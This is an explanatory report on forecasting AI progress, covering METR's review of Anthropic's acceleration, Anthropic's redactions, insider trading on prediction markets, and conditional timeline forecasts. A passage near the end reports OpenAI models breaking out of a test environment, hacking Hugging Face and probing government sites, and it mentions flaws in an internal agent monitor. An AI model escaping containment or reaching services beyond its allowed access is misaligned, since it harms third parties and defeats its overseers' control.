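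California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Buck and Anders consider this a weak form of the transparency that would give outsiders some of the information they lack. But the reports are confidential, so they mainly inform the state. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so an agent that enters a government portal without hurting anyone may not count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

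Anthropic's preparations to go public have added another source of information. A company can be sued over a misleading prospectus, so its lawyers have reason to mention any risk, including those its marketing staff would leave out.

Finally, a company can let outsiders look at its private evidence, on terms that vary a lot. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's review of a different part of the same report drew on a much deeper study.

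### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

According to the passages thezvi quotes from METR's report, the material the team received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

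The study's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before uses data from unreleased models. METR could place these on the same timeline as released models by using the date when most employees got access to each one.

According to Brinsa, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

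METR drew its overall conclusion from the redacted evidence as well as the scores. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attached no probability to this range, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

METR then looked for causes. It was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If causes combine by multiplying, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}\approx1.7$. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this figure from METR's estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*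 before moving their forecasts earlier.

The 80% figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. Most of METR's work was about people using AI as an assistant. Researchers described only "signs of life" of AI making major contributions to model training on its own.

METR also considered whether a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, might stop the acceleration. It saw no evidence that one would within 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding had changed several times as more information arrived.

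### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

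Even the full report might not have settled the matter. METR notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and so increase the risk METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to protect a commercial lead would make the same one.

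### Checks that outsiders can make

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published scores differently. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. If so, Rodriguez reports, the underlying pace is only about 1.4 times the old one. Buck Shlegeris, the Redwood researcher who drafted the essay on inside information, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. That is a fair account of how METR reasoned, but outsiders can't see the redacted evidence and so can't use it to answer Ord themselves.

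METR also got 1.4, by a different route, when it included models from every developer. As a made-up example, if Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 20, its pace has doubled. But if the best models from any company used to improve by 14 points a year, the same 20 points is about 1.4 times the earlier pace. METR thought Anthropic might have been catching up, or its earlier models might have been less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the question on public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

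As a different check, Cotra (2026) asked in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster researchers would have to work for capabilities to improve twice as fast. She took no part in her METR colleagues' study and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

Capabilities grow through more training compute, at a rate $g_c$, and through better algorithms, at a rate $g_s$. If total growth doubles while $g_c$ stays the same, algorithms have to improve faster by a factor of

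$$\frac{2(g_c+g_s)-g_c}{g_s}=2+\frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

If compute previously provided a third to a half of all progress, this comes to 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power hasn't sped up, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires the square of that increase in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff had reported about 12 times in informal polls.

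The match depends on weighting labour and experiments equally, so it is less impressive than it looks. Suppose algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If labour has a quarter of the weight, the required uplift is $2.5^4\approx39$, and an uplift of 12 would fall far short. If labour has three-quarters, an uplift of about 3.4 is enough. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and the polls consisted of emoji reactions in a chat application. Her argument does show, however, that staff feeling twice as productive would be weak evidence that progress had doubled, because a doubling requires a much larger uplift.

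### One threshold, seven statements

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Between August and November 2026, the public and METR could have read these statements about it:

| Date | Where it appeared | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
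| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2; might well exceed it |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Early November | Anthropic's prospectus | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 times |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
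| 10 November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* how the last two rows can both be true, although they look contradictory. The system card concerns a single released model, while the determination in the prospectus rests on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Someone who read only the system card would have misjudged the company's position.

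The August statements are more troubling. Brinsa reports that METR used numbers from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. "Less than 2" was accurate, but most readers wouldn't have guessed 1.97 from it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

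METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May, when it found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that the company had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

A forecaster can still learn from such documents by treating each statement as a bound. By late September, Anthropic's public statements implied a speed-up between 1.5 and 2. A company that states only which side of a threshold it is on might be very close to it.

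### Updating on evidence nobody else can check

How far should a report like METR's move someone who can't see the evidence? Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to the claim that a company's research has doubled in pace. An evaluator with private access then reports that it has. If the claim is true, such a report would appear 60% of the time, and if it's false, 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim becomes

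$$\frac{0.3\times0.6}{0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.2}\approx56\%$$

This assumes that the report reflects the facts to a known degree. Suppose there's only a 70% chance that it's informative in this way. Otherwise the evaluator misread the data, or saw a misleading selection, and would have written the same report 40% of the time whether or not the claim was true. The chance of seeing the report is then

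$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.4=0.54$$

if the claim is true, and

$$0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.4=0.26$$

if it's false. The report is now only about twice as likely under a true claim, instead of three times, and the probability rises to 47%.

Doubts about the evaluator also limit how far even very strong hidden evidence should move a forecaster. If an informative report would always appear when the claim was true and never when it was false, the same 30% chance that the report is uninformative should still keep her estimate to about 75%. More dramatic wording from the evaluator shouldn't raise it further unless she also has a reason to trust the evaluator more, or evidence from another source.

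There are a few reasons to trust METR's report. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could remove evidence. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they weren't just confirming what they already believed. McCandlish agreed with many of their conclusions, though Anthropic was about to sell shares and rapid progress attracts investors.

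There are also reasons for doubt. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. One member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR's staff disagreed among themselves, which suggests that another competent team could have reached a somewhat different figure from the same records.

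A forecaster should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Within a week, Cotra, thezvi, and Lifland and colleagues had all written that METR's report pointed to faster progress. If she treated these reactions as three separate reports, each twice as likely if the claim were true than if it were false, she would go from 30% to 79%. But they were all reacting to METR's report, so where they did no checking of their own, she should stay at 47%. Tadepalli's test on public data deserves some extra weight because it could have come out the other way.

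### When silence is evidence

Silence can be treated in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to a company having a much stronger model than any it has released. The company has announced nothing. If it would have announced such a model 80% of the time, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.3\times0.2+0.7\times1}\approx8\%$$

How much a company's silence lowers the probability that it has an undisclosed model depends on how likely it would have been to announce one. If a forecaster starts at 30% and thinks the company would have announced such a model only 10% of the time, hearing nothing lowers her estimate only to 28%.

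A developer's silence about training compute is now hardly ever informative. Costa's audit found no compute estimate for any of the closed systems released in 2026, so another missing figure is routine secrecy. A missing benchmark score is more informative if the company has published its score on that benchmark with every earlier release. Silence about an incident also becomes more informative once a legal deadline for reporting it has passed, as long as the law clearly covers that kind of incident.

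An honest company can also be silent about an incident because its monitoring missed it. Bot Mutiny notes in a separate item that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production, but METR hasn't verified this.

A developer's decision to cancel a planned outside check is more informative than a refusal that everyone expected. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety research, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion. An unflattering figure would explain the decision, but so would a figure that rivals could use, or a shortage of staff time. It's reasonable to raise the probability of an unflattering figure a little, but a larger increase is hard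 to justify.

Outsiders can infer very little from the redactions about whether the acceleration is real. Anthropic would probably have redacted estimates of algorithmic progress whether they had doubled or stayed flat, because knowing what didn't work also saves a rival time.

If a company can veto publication of a review, outsiders may not notice that one was withheld. Suppose reviewers approve a company's safety case 80% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it isn't. If the company commissions one review and publishes the result, an approval is 2.7 times as likely when the case is sound as when it isn't. But if the company can ask three independent reviewers and publish any favourable verdict, it will have an approval to publish 99% of the time when the case is sound and 66% of the time when it isn't. A published approval is then only 1.5 times as likely when the case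 is sound. There's no sign that Anthropic did this with the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who expected different terms for later work. A public list of commissioned reviews would let readers rule out such selective publication.

### Likelihood and confidence

The forecaster in the earlier example ended up at 47%. Someone who knew nothing about the company might say "about even" and mean nearly the same thing. The two differ in how easily they would change their minds. If the forecaster learned that the report was sound, she would move to 56%, and if she learned that it was worthless, she would return to 30%.

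Intelligence analysts regularly make judgements from evidence that their readers can't see, and they distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgement. ICD 203, a US directive on analytic standards, ties words for likelihood to ranges of probability, so "likely" means 55 to 80%. Confidence refers to the basis for the judgement, such as the quality of the sources. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. For example, "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" can sound like a prediction that no attack will come.

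Britain has a similar scale, which its National Cyber Security Centre used in a 2025 assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. The centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusions more effective, which means a probability of at least 95%. It considered fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish "unlikely" in that period, which means about 25 to 35%. These terms don't indicate whether a judgement came from intercepted messages or from a meeting of experts. Readers need that information separately to decide how much a new report should shift the 25 to 35% estimate.

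In the same form, METR's conclusion would be that Anthropic's progress has *likely* about doubled. A separate sentence would give low to moderate confidence, because METR had unusual access to records but the evidence had several plausible readings and the team disagreed. The public can't check most of that evidence, so its confidence should be lower than METR's, even if its central estimate is the same.

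### How much is inside information worth?

Shlegeris and his co-author tried to quantify the value of inside information by comparing a job at a frontier AI company with a crystal ball that shows everything an outsider will know $n$ months from now. They define that value as the $n$ at which Shlegeris would be indifferent between the two. He guessed 2.5 months, and the median answer from the company employees he asked was similar.

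Buck and Anders give several reasons why the number is so small. Competition makes companies release models soon after finishing them. Employees learn mainly about their own company, and don't see everything even there. Open-weight models aren't far behind the best closed ones and reveal a good deal about how developers train them. Insiders have also been wrong about their own field. ChatGPT's success, for example, surprised people who had worked on it.

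They name some secrets that would have helped outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI knew how best to balance a model's size against its training data before Google DeepMind published the result. OpenAI was at first very secretive about training models to reason step by step. They think the most valuable private knowledge today is how companies train models to behave safely and how their leaders react to bad news, most of which would never appear in a benchmark score.

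The estimate is for a well-connected researcher who talks to company staff all the time. For a forecaster who relies on published documents, $n$ would be larger.

Redwood's essay also contains the best argument on the other side. If one company's AI speeds up its research and it pulls clearly ahead, it faces less pressure to release its best models, so the gap between internal and public models could widen. The same number of months would also contain more progress. This is how much longer the time horizon of the best internal model would be than that of the best public one, starting from METR's doubling time of 131 days:

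| Delay before release | At the old pace | At twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 7 months | 3.1 times | 9.5 times |

The seven-month row shows the delay before GPT-4's release. If delays returned to that length at today's pace of progress, public models would be a poor guide to what the leading company could do.

METR's study gives some evidence for both views. In the spring, Todd judged from public data in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. A large and unsustainable increase in training compute might have explained the jump at Mythos. METR could use compute records to rule out faster compute growth as the cause of the wider acceleration, which no outsider could have done. Outsiders came much closer on the size of the acceleration. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate only from 1.7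 to 1.9, and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly warned in September that AI was helping to build its successors.

So inside information probably adds little to a forecast of next quarter's public benchmark scores. It adds much more when the question is why progress has sped up, or whether a company has crossed its own safety threshold. It also matters more to people who had discounted what the companies were saying in public. Even Shlegeris, who had valued it at 2.5 months, now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and Rodriguez presents him as one of the people whose views METR's report changed. (Some people with inside information bet on it, which gives outsiders another way to detect it.)

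A forecaster can allow for a widening gap between internal and public models without knowing whether it has widened. Suppose progress has doubled in pace, and she gives an 80% chance to a delay of 2.5 months and a 20% chance to seven months. Her median estimate is that the best internal model has 2.2 times the time horizon of the best public one. Her mean estimate is 3.7 times, and more than half of that comes from the seven-month case.

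## Prediction markets and traders with inside information

Prediction markets sell contracts on future events. Two of the major sites, Polymarket and Kalshi, list contracts on when AI companies will release their next models, so an employee who can't tell outsiders a launch date can still bet on it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, oversees Kalshi. Polymarket has mostly operated from outside the US, and a public blockchain records its trades under pseudonyms.

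### From a price to a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on a model's release by 30 September costs 65 cents. A buyer who gives the release a probability of $p$ expects to gain $p-0.65$ dollars per contract, so she should buy if $p$ is above 0.65. Someone with a lower estimate can buy "no" for about 35 cents. Trading moves the price until few people want to trade more, which is why National Law Review's *Public Company Considerations for Prediction Markets* treats the price as a measure of what traders expect.

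Suppose an employee knows that the launch is set for 20 September. The price is 40 cents, and other traders offer 1,000 contracts at every cent from 41 upwards. If she buys everything up to 80 cents, she spends $24,200, collects $40,000 when the model comes out, and leaves the price at about 80 cents. Outsiders can see that somebody bet a lot on an early launch, but not why. If only 100 contracts were on offer at each price, she or a trader with no inside information could move the price just as far for $2,420.

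Other traders may copy an insider's trades. KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) describes how Discord users search for unusually large trades and encourage each other to follow them. The price can therefore move much further than the insider's own money would move it.

Several things, including fees and thin trading, can keep a contract's price from matching the event's probability. Hari (2026), in *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, gives Kalshi's fee as $0.07\,c\,(1-c)$ dollars per contract, where $c$ is the price in dollars. At a price of 50 cents the fee is 1.75 cents, so a trader who believes the probability is 51% has no financial reason to correct the price. Thin trading usually matters more. Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026), a contract on the successor to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, displayed a 74% chance of release by the end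 of the year when total trading volume was $1.

Attitudes to risk matter too, because few people will stake everything on a belief. In a standard model, each trader maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, and the price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their shares of the money:

$$c=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

If traders with 90% of the money think an event has a 50% chance of happening, and an insider with the other 10% is certain it will happen, the price of a contract that pays $1 if it does rises only to 55 cents, unless the others notice her trading and change their minds. Some people also buy contracts as insurance or entertainment, and may knowingly pay more than the odds justify.

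### What OpenAI confirmed and what others inferred

OpenAI has confirmed that it dismissed an employee who, in the words of a message to staff from Fidji Simo, its CEO of Applications, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* describes the message, quoting a Wired report from February 2026. A spokesperson said company policy forbids this use of information. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders don't know which contracts the employee bought or whether the bets moved a price.

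Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (the accounts that hold traders' money) as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. It considered each account's age, trading history and bet size, among other factors. The flagged bets were on the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. Two days after the board removed him in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded from it again.

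A count of suspicious wallets doesn't show how many belonged to insiders. In a made-up example, 10,000 wallets bet on OpenAI events and insiders own 100 of them. If a screening method flags 40% of the insiders' wallets and 0.4% of the rest, it flags about 40 wallets from each group, so about half of the flagged wallets don't belong to insiders.

The strongest pattern came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. This would be a strange coincidence if the wallets were unrelated, but one person could have opened all 13, and that person might have been a contractor or an employee's friend. It would also help to know how many new wallets made large bets on the wrong outcome.

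The evidence that insiders bet on GPT-5.2's release is weaker. The Information reported that a handful of accounts bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Employees could have made those bets, but so could people who had heard an accurate rumour.

Prosecutors have described a case at Google in much more detail, although it concerned search trends, not AI models. They allege that Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer, made $1.2 million on Polymarket by using internal data on the most-searched people of 2025. According to WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets when the data showed the singer D4vd ahead. If that is right, outsiders who followed even a well-placed insider's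 early bets would have picked the wrong name. In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

### The Astra market

OpenAI announced Astra on 1 August 2026, and Polymarket opened a market on its release the same day. On 7 August OpenAI said it had slowed the release over possible cybersecurity risks. These were the prices for two of the deadlines afterwards:

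| Astra released by | 14 August | About 18 August |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 40% | 59% |
| 30 September | 78% | 72% |

The first column comes from Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), and the second from 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese report that relays Yahoo Finance. The report appeared on the morning of 19 August in Taiwan, when it was still the evening of 18 August in New York. It mentions the slowdown but not the training pause that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, so the traders may not have known about the pause.

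Subtracting one price from the other gives the probability of a release in the second half of September, which fell from 38% to 13% in about four days. A few large bets, rather than a major change of opinion, could have caused much of that drop, because people had traded only $13,473 on the 15 September deadline by 14 August.

The rules of the Astra contract required OpenAI to make the model available to the general public. An open beta or open waiting list would count, but a closed beta or other private access would not. The model could have a different name if OpenAI or credible reporting confirmed that it was Astra. A separate contract required a model called GPT-6. That contract cost 21 cents for 15 September, according to Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket's data. At about the same time, the Astra contract for that date cost 40 cents. Someone who used the GPT-6 price to estimate the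 chance of a launch would have arrived at 21% rather than 40% because of the name requirement.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but only to a limited group of organisations. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, a Russian-language report, adds that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get access in the following days. Under Polymarket's rules, the limited launch shouldn't have counted as a release, but the wider one should have. If OpenAI kept to its timetable, the contract for 15 September paid out. The delay in wider access mattered much more for the contract on a release by 3 September, which stood at 85.5% the day before. It is unclear how Polymarket settled that contract.

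Traders also had to predict whether OpenAI would name Astra GPT-6. On 2 September, Kalshi's contract on a model called "GPT-6 or greater" before October rose from a low of 17 cents at 11 a.m. to between 83 and 85 cents by 12:30. Hari found no OpenAI statement that explained the jump. None of OpenAI's five posts about Astra had used the name GPT-6. Six AI models that were shown this record but no prices gave the name a median probability of 39%. By the afternoon, the prices of Kalshi's GPT-6 and Astra contracts implied a probability of about 89%.

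Hari argued that the jump showed only how confident the traders were. The next day OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. Someone may well have learned the name early, but traders had been about as confident in the opposite direction that same morning, and a forecaster who trusted a sudden move at 11 a.m. would have been badly misled.

The launch also doesn't show whether 59 cents was a good price in mid-August, since a single outcome can't test calibration. If events priced at 59 cents really happened 70% of the time, a researcher would need about 150 independent markets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Polymarket's markets on other Astra deadlines don't add independent tests, because one launch date settles all of them.

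### Should insiders trade?

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that informed trading is bad for other traders but good for anyone who wants information. An employee who bets on a launch date reveals something her company would have kept secret for weeks. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the financial incentive to "divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

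An employee who trades on a company's release plans breaks a promise to keep them secret, and rivals can learn from the market price as easily as forecasters can. Companies may respond by telling fewer employees about their plans. An employee with a bet on a release might also try to change the outcome, for example by delaying a final check past a deadline.

Insiders can also drive away the people they need to trade with. Suppose an event has an even chance, and a dealer sets prices that let her break even. One trader in ten knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. Buy orders then make up 55% of all orders if the event will happen and 45% if it won't, so the dealer must charge 55 cents for a contract and can pay only 45. If four traders in ten know the outcome, those prices become 70 and 30 cents, and an ordinary trader loses 20 cents per contract on average. Many will leave,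 which raises the share of insiders and widens the gap further. Astral Codex Ten is probably right about a market that already has plenty of ordinary traders, but a market known for insiders may not keep them.

### Tighter rules in 2026

National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that the CFTC, a US regulator, treats a trade as fraud if the trader breaches a duty to the source of the information, such as an employer. Trading on one's own information isn't insider trading under this theory. When the former congressman George Santos allegedly bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, the CFTC accused him of manipulation instead, because he had allegedly misled people about his plans. By the same reasoning, an AI company that bet on its own launch date might not be guilty of insider trading, but it could be accused of manipulation if it also misled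 people about the date.

The CFTC has had the necessary rule since 2011, but it did not bring its first insider trading case over event contracts until 23 April 2026, according to National Law Review's *Insider Predicting?*. That case concerned a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation in Venezuela. By October the agency had brought four enforcement actions over prediction markets, including the manipulation case against Santos. In September it warned exchanges about contracts on what a person will say or which events they will attend, as Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports. In early October the CFTC was seeking White House approval for two new rules, according to Mamudi's *CFTC proposes new rules to secure control over prediction markets* (2026).

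Exchanges have become stricter too. In February, Kalshi published the results of an insider-trading investigation for the first time. GBH (2026) reports that Kalshi suspended one of the YouTube creator MrBeast's editors, who had bet about $4,000 on markets related to MrBeast. By the end of May, Polymarket, whose chief executive had welcomed traders with an edge, had rewritten its rules on who may trade. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) notes that some exchanges now forbid trades that federal law may allow. If these rules work, prices in markets on model releases will contain less private information than they did in 2025, and a sudden jump will be weaker evidence of a leak.

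### Why there is no good price for misuse

Release dates suit these markets because the company announces the result, traders get their money within weeks, and many people follow the news. Even so, the Astra market attracted only $161,418 in its first two weeks, while 商傳媒 puts trading across all prediction markets at $2 billion a week. Much of that money goes on sport, which made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume when Astral Codex Ten checked.

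A contract on a secret capability can pay out only if someone reveals the capability. Its price is therefore closer to

$$q\times d$$

where $q$ is the probability that the capability exists and $d$ is the chance that the public learns of it before the deadline. A price of 6 cents fits a 60% chance of existence with a 10% chance of disclosure, or the reverse. Traders can avoid some of this by betting on published benchmark scores, but then a score that the company keeps private counts for nothing. One such contract on Astra cost 24 cents in mid-August, and Orrery (2026) showed no recent trades in it.

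Misuse is even harder to forecast with prediction markets. Victims may not notice an attack for months, and investigators may never establish whether the attacker used AI. Prices for rare events also tend to stay too high. Suppose an AI-assisted disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening within a year, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 2 cents. Someone who knows this can buy "no" for 98 cents and expect to gain 1.5 cents, which is less than many savings accounts pay. She therefore has little reason to correct a price that is four times the true probability.

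US regulators have disliked contracts that might seem insensitive, such as bets on wars, and contracts on attacks would raise the same objection. Attackers know the most about a planned attack, and they could profit by betting on it and then carrying it out. It is therefore probably good that forecasters lack this source of inside information.

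## Forecasts that depend on developers' decisions

The price of a contract on a model's release reflects traders' guesses about what the company will decide. Most people who forecast AI capabilities instead assume that developers will behave in a particular way and forecast what happens if they do.

The AI Futures Project has made forecasts that are conditional on how fast developers choose to go. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave their dates for an Automated Coder "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". In November, they all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is an AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

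Forecasting this way makes sense because outsiders can study how fast the technology could advance, even if they do it badly, but they have almost no evidence about how a company's board will react to an alarming test result.

### How the condition gets lost

The condition of going as fast as is technically feasible rules out even a two-week safety pause, but the condition of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" seems to allow one, though people could disagree about what counts as substantial. This matters because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition holds. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters could point to a pause and argue that their forecast never applied, and critics could reply that the pause was too short to count.

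It's also easy to drop the condition when repeating a date. The title of the November post ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", with no condition. The summary includes the condition in its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, but not in the next sentence, which gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A journalist could quote that sentence accurately and still present a conditional forecast as an unconditional one. In August the group had added a clarification that its forecasts were conditional, which suggests that some readers had been taking them as unconditional.

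### Adding the missing probability

An overall forecast needs two more numbers: the chance of a slowdown, $s$, and the probability of the milestone if there is one. Then

$$P(\text{milestone})=s\times P(\text{milestone, if slowdown})+(1-s)\times P(\text{milestone, if full speed})$$

As an invented example, suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date at full speed and a 20% chance under a slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown is 35%, the overall probability is $0.35\times20\%+0.65\times60\%=46\%$. Other estimates of that chance give other answers:

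| Chance of a slowdown | Probability of the milestone |
|---|---|
| 10% | 56% |
| 35% | 46% |
| 60% | 36% |

Someone who repeats the 60% without its condition is in effect assuming that there is no chance of a slowdown.

A forecaster who finds 10%, 35% and 60% equally likely should use their average, 35%, which again gives 46%. Publishing the whole table is still worthwhile because a reader who knows more about the companies' plans can pick a different row.

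### What developers did in 2026

Events in 2026 show how hard it is to estimate the chance of a slowdown. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

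A month later OpenAI paused again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was its second pause in three months. The public learned of it on 25 September. According to *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, the company said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

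On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training on 1 October. The models no longer had internet access during training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have begun around 20 September. Outsiders learned of the pause about five days after it started, and of its end about three weeks after training resumed. A forecaster who raised her estimate of a slowdown on 15 October because OpenAI had stopped training would have been using information that was two weeks out of date.

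Even the reason for the pause was unclear at first. Early reports linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. The Tribune later reported that the cause was a research model that had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

Here are the year's main public decisions about slowing down, with what is known about each by early December:

| Month | Decision | What followed |
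|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if safeguards are inadequate | In November it delays a training run anyway |
| August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training | Largest run restarts on 28 August |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again | Training resumes on 1 October |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It launches GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
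| November | Anthropic delays its next model's initial training by at least six weeks | Start planned for January |

*Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse in safety tests. A forecaster who gave its release a low probability was right, but if she had also concluded that OpenAI wouldn't release a stronger model that year, she would have been proved wrong within about seven weeks.

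This record can support very different estimates. If pauses happen at random, two in three months implies about a 98% chance of at least one more in the next six months. But that three-month window starts with a pause, which exaggerates the rate. Counting two pauses over the first eleven months of 2026 lowers the chance to 66%. If the question is whether a leading company will stop for a year or more, the record contains no examples.

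### Short pauses and long ones

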